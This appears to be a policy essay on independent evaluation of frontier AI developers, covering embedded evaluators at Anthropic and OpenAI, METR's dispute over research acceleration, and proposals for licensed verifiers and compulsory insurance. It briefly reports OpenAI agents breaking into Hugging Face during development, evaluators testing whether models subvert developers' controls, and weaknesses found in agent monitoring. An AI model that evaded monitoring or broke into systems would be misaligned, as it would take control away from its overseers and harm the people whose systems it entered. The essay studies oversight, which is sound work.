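Most of the safeguards proposed for AI auditors already applied to audits of the ordinary plants in Gujarat. The auditors were licensed, could keep a client only for a limited time, and could be punished for false reports, but more than a quarter of the audits were still false. Similar rules for AI evaluators may not achieve much if the developer still chooses and pays them.

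The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution readings. Two honest teams that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two honest AI evaluators can get different results because one gave the model more time or better tools. Repeating the same test on the same version of the model would catch an invented result, but it wouldn't reveal that the test was badly designed.

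Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, while there are only a few frontier developers. Suppose an auditor falsifies its reports on 15 plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a recheck. The chance of at least one recheck is about 96%. At the same recheck rate, an evaluator that falsified its reports on three AI developers would face only a 49% chance. Officials could solve this by rechecking every AI assessment, which would be affordable with so few of them.

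The biggest difference is the regulator's legal power. It could close a plant and cut off its water and electricity if the plant failed to submit an audit, so factories had to accept the auditor they drew. No public body can currently assign an evaluator to an American AI developer, so developers choose which evaluators to let in.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

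Evaluators had been asking for this because they usually saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. Outsiders who test a finished model also can't see whether the company's own monitoring works. METR staff had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents during a three-week exercise in March, and they later did the same at OpenAI in a joint exercise with Redwood Research, according to METR's *Updates*.

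Anthropic began first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic is also using the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

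A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a narrower job:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is spending six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
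- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

The terms that Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out can be compared with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, tests and records, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
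| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing about internal-only models can appear |
| Openness about limits | METR can disclose whether redactions affected its findings | Transluce can disclose this, and which requests OpenAI refused |

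Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed, but welcomed the work because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027.

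The evaluators have some freedom within their assignments. METR, for example, can set its own priorities inside the training run it is examining. But an evaluator restricted to one run needs permission to follow a lead into another. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff members, which it can justify on security grounds.

The developers have given up more control over what evaluators may publish. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication.

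The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most important restriction in Transluce's terms, because embedded evaluators are supposed to find problems that appear before release. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's directors will learn more than the public. That committee also hears disputes that Transluce can't settle with OpenAI's executives.

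Money is less of a problem for METR than it was in Gujarat. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and free use of their models. METR is funded by donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026. It could survive financially without Anthropic's goodwill, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do this work.

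Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which may well make OpenAI's models safer but isn't an independent check on OpenAI.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

The best test of an evaluator's independence is whether it publishes conclusions unwelcome to the company hosting it. METR did this on 5 November 2026, when it criticised Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

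In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR had read, was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

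The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed if the pace doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

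METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

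Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable for a report on how to do AI research faster, but a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

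The new terms improved on METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the earlier agreement, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's prepublication check. But if a company vetoes a review, outsiders may never learn that it existed.

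Anthropic's public position also changed that month. Shortly before METR published, the company said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's work may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic was already close to this position in its first filing.

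So METR was willing to contradict Anthropic publicly on an important question. This answers part of the criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which had argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

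The November review doesn't settle the question of authority. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain but couldn't stay. Amodei's comparison to bank supervision fails on this point, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* similarly explains that METR had not intended to claim that it was auditing companies or providing meaningful oversight.

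### What companies do with outside findings

An honest report improves safety only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies act on such reports. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published since March 2023. They judged that 179 of these pointed to a significant risk in an identifiable company's models.

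For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company publicly described a fix, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and connected it to the finding. Companies probably ignored a smaller share than this, because they may fix a weakness without announcing it, which outsiders can't verify, or without crediting the outsider who found it.

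Governments did little more. In a slightly larger set of 211 adverse findings, the researchers found policy responses to 40, only one of which involved binding action. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants presumably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to see the new reports and punish them. Embedded evaluators may find more problems than outsiders do, but a developer with no duty to respond still decides what happens next.

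The Belfer Center recommends formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, transport and finance. A simple version would give a company 30 days to fix a serious problem or explain publicly why it disagreed. The evaluator would then test again.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for developers

Another group of proposals would give private evaluators a legal role. The state would set safety outcomes and license several independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify developers that meet those outcomes. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets". Dean Ball developed a related plan, which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

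*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification. Certified developers would have to meet a heightened standard of care and, in return, would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He argues that several private bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and governments could see which worked best.

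He would also certify companies instead of individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and a threshold that applies only to the most advanced models today will soon apply to small firms' models too. Company-wide certification could also cover models that a developer uses internally and never releases.

Legislators have taken up the idea in different forms:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.
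- California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards. It failed.
- Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state can approve up to five verifiers. A certificate will help a company in court but won't protect it completely.

This division of labour deals with part of the problem of control, because developers can't remove an expensive hazard from the standard by dominating a committee if the state chooses the dangers and the pass marks. But AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, as the plants in Gujarat did, and that this would reward lenient verifiers. Credit rating agencies face the same pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the first seemed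 to have more business at stake.

Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and would have the government authorise and oversee the private bodies to guard against it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes more safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers, standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and people moving between auditors and developers would face waiting periods. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the non-profit body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002.

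These protections would help, especially if the auditor of auditors repeated some of the tests itself. But apart from such rechecks, few of them go further than Gujarat's original rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* does call for exploring payment models that make auditors less dependent on developers. Such reform is rare. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no country or industry that had fundamentally changed its auditors' incentives. When Congress reformed company audits in 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

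### Varied tests or strict ones

Competition between certifiers keeps tests varied but rewards leniency, while a single common test reduces both the variety and the reward for leniency. Much of this dilemma comes from letting developers choose their certifiers, so assigning certifiers at random would ease it.

The earlier example of four evaluators, each with an independent 50% chance of spotting a hazard, shows how much the choice matters:

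| Arrangement | Chance of blocking the dangerous model |
| --- | --- |
| Developer tries all four and keeps the first pass | 6% |
| Everyone uses one shared test | 50% |
| An official draws one evaluator at random | 50% |
| An official draws two, and either can block release | 75% |

Drawing one evaluator does no better than the shared test for a single model, but it has an advantage over time because developers can't tune their models to one known test, and an evaluator that finds a new kind of hazard can warn the others. Drawing two evaluators costs more and produces more false alarms. If each independently flags a safe model 10% of the time, at least one will flag it 19% of the time.

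This safeguard works only if the evaluators differ from one another. Few organisations are qualified at present, and METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a hazard that its methods miss could go unnoticed at both companies. An industry body that decided who qualified as an auditor could shrink the pool further. Governments could widen it by paying for new evaluators, or by licensing a group that is good at testing for one danger without requiring it to cover all of them.

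### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes changing the incentive by requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's risks and then pay if it got them wrong. Developers could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money. Insurers could also use different tests, which would preserve some variety.

The incentive is weaker for rare disasters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. An insurer would need to charge $10 million a year to break even, before expenses. A careless competitor charges $2 million. It will lose $8 million a year on average, but it has a 90% chance of going ten years without paying a claim. Its managers could win most of the market and collect bonuses for ten years before anyone learned that their tests were poor.

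Insurers also care only about losses they have to cover. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer gains nothing by distinguishing a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one. It also has little reason to test for harms that nobody can trace to a particular model, because lawsuits over them would probably fail. Regulators could require higher limits, but insurers may not be willing to offer them. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks, and it urges governments to decide quickly.

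Insurance also works poorly with Ball's plan. Insurers test carefully because their customers can be sued, but Ball would reward certified developers with protection from some of those lawsuits. A certified developer's insurer would then have little reason to check whether criminals could misuse the model. Certification and insurance can coexist more easily under Connecticut's approach, because a certified company there can still lose in court.
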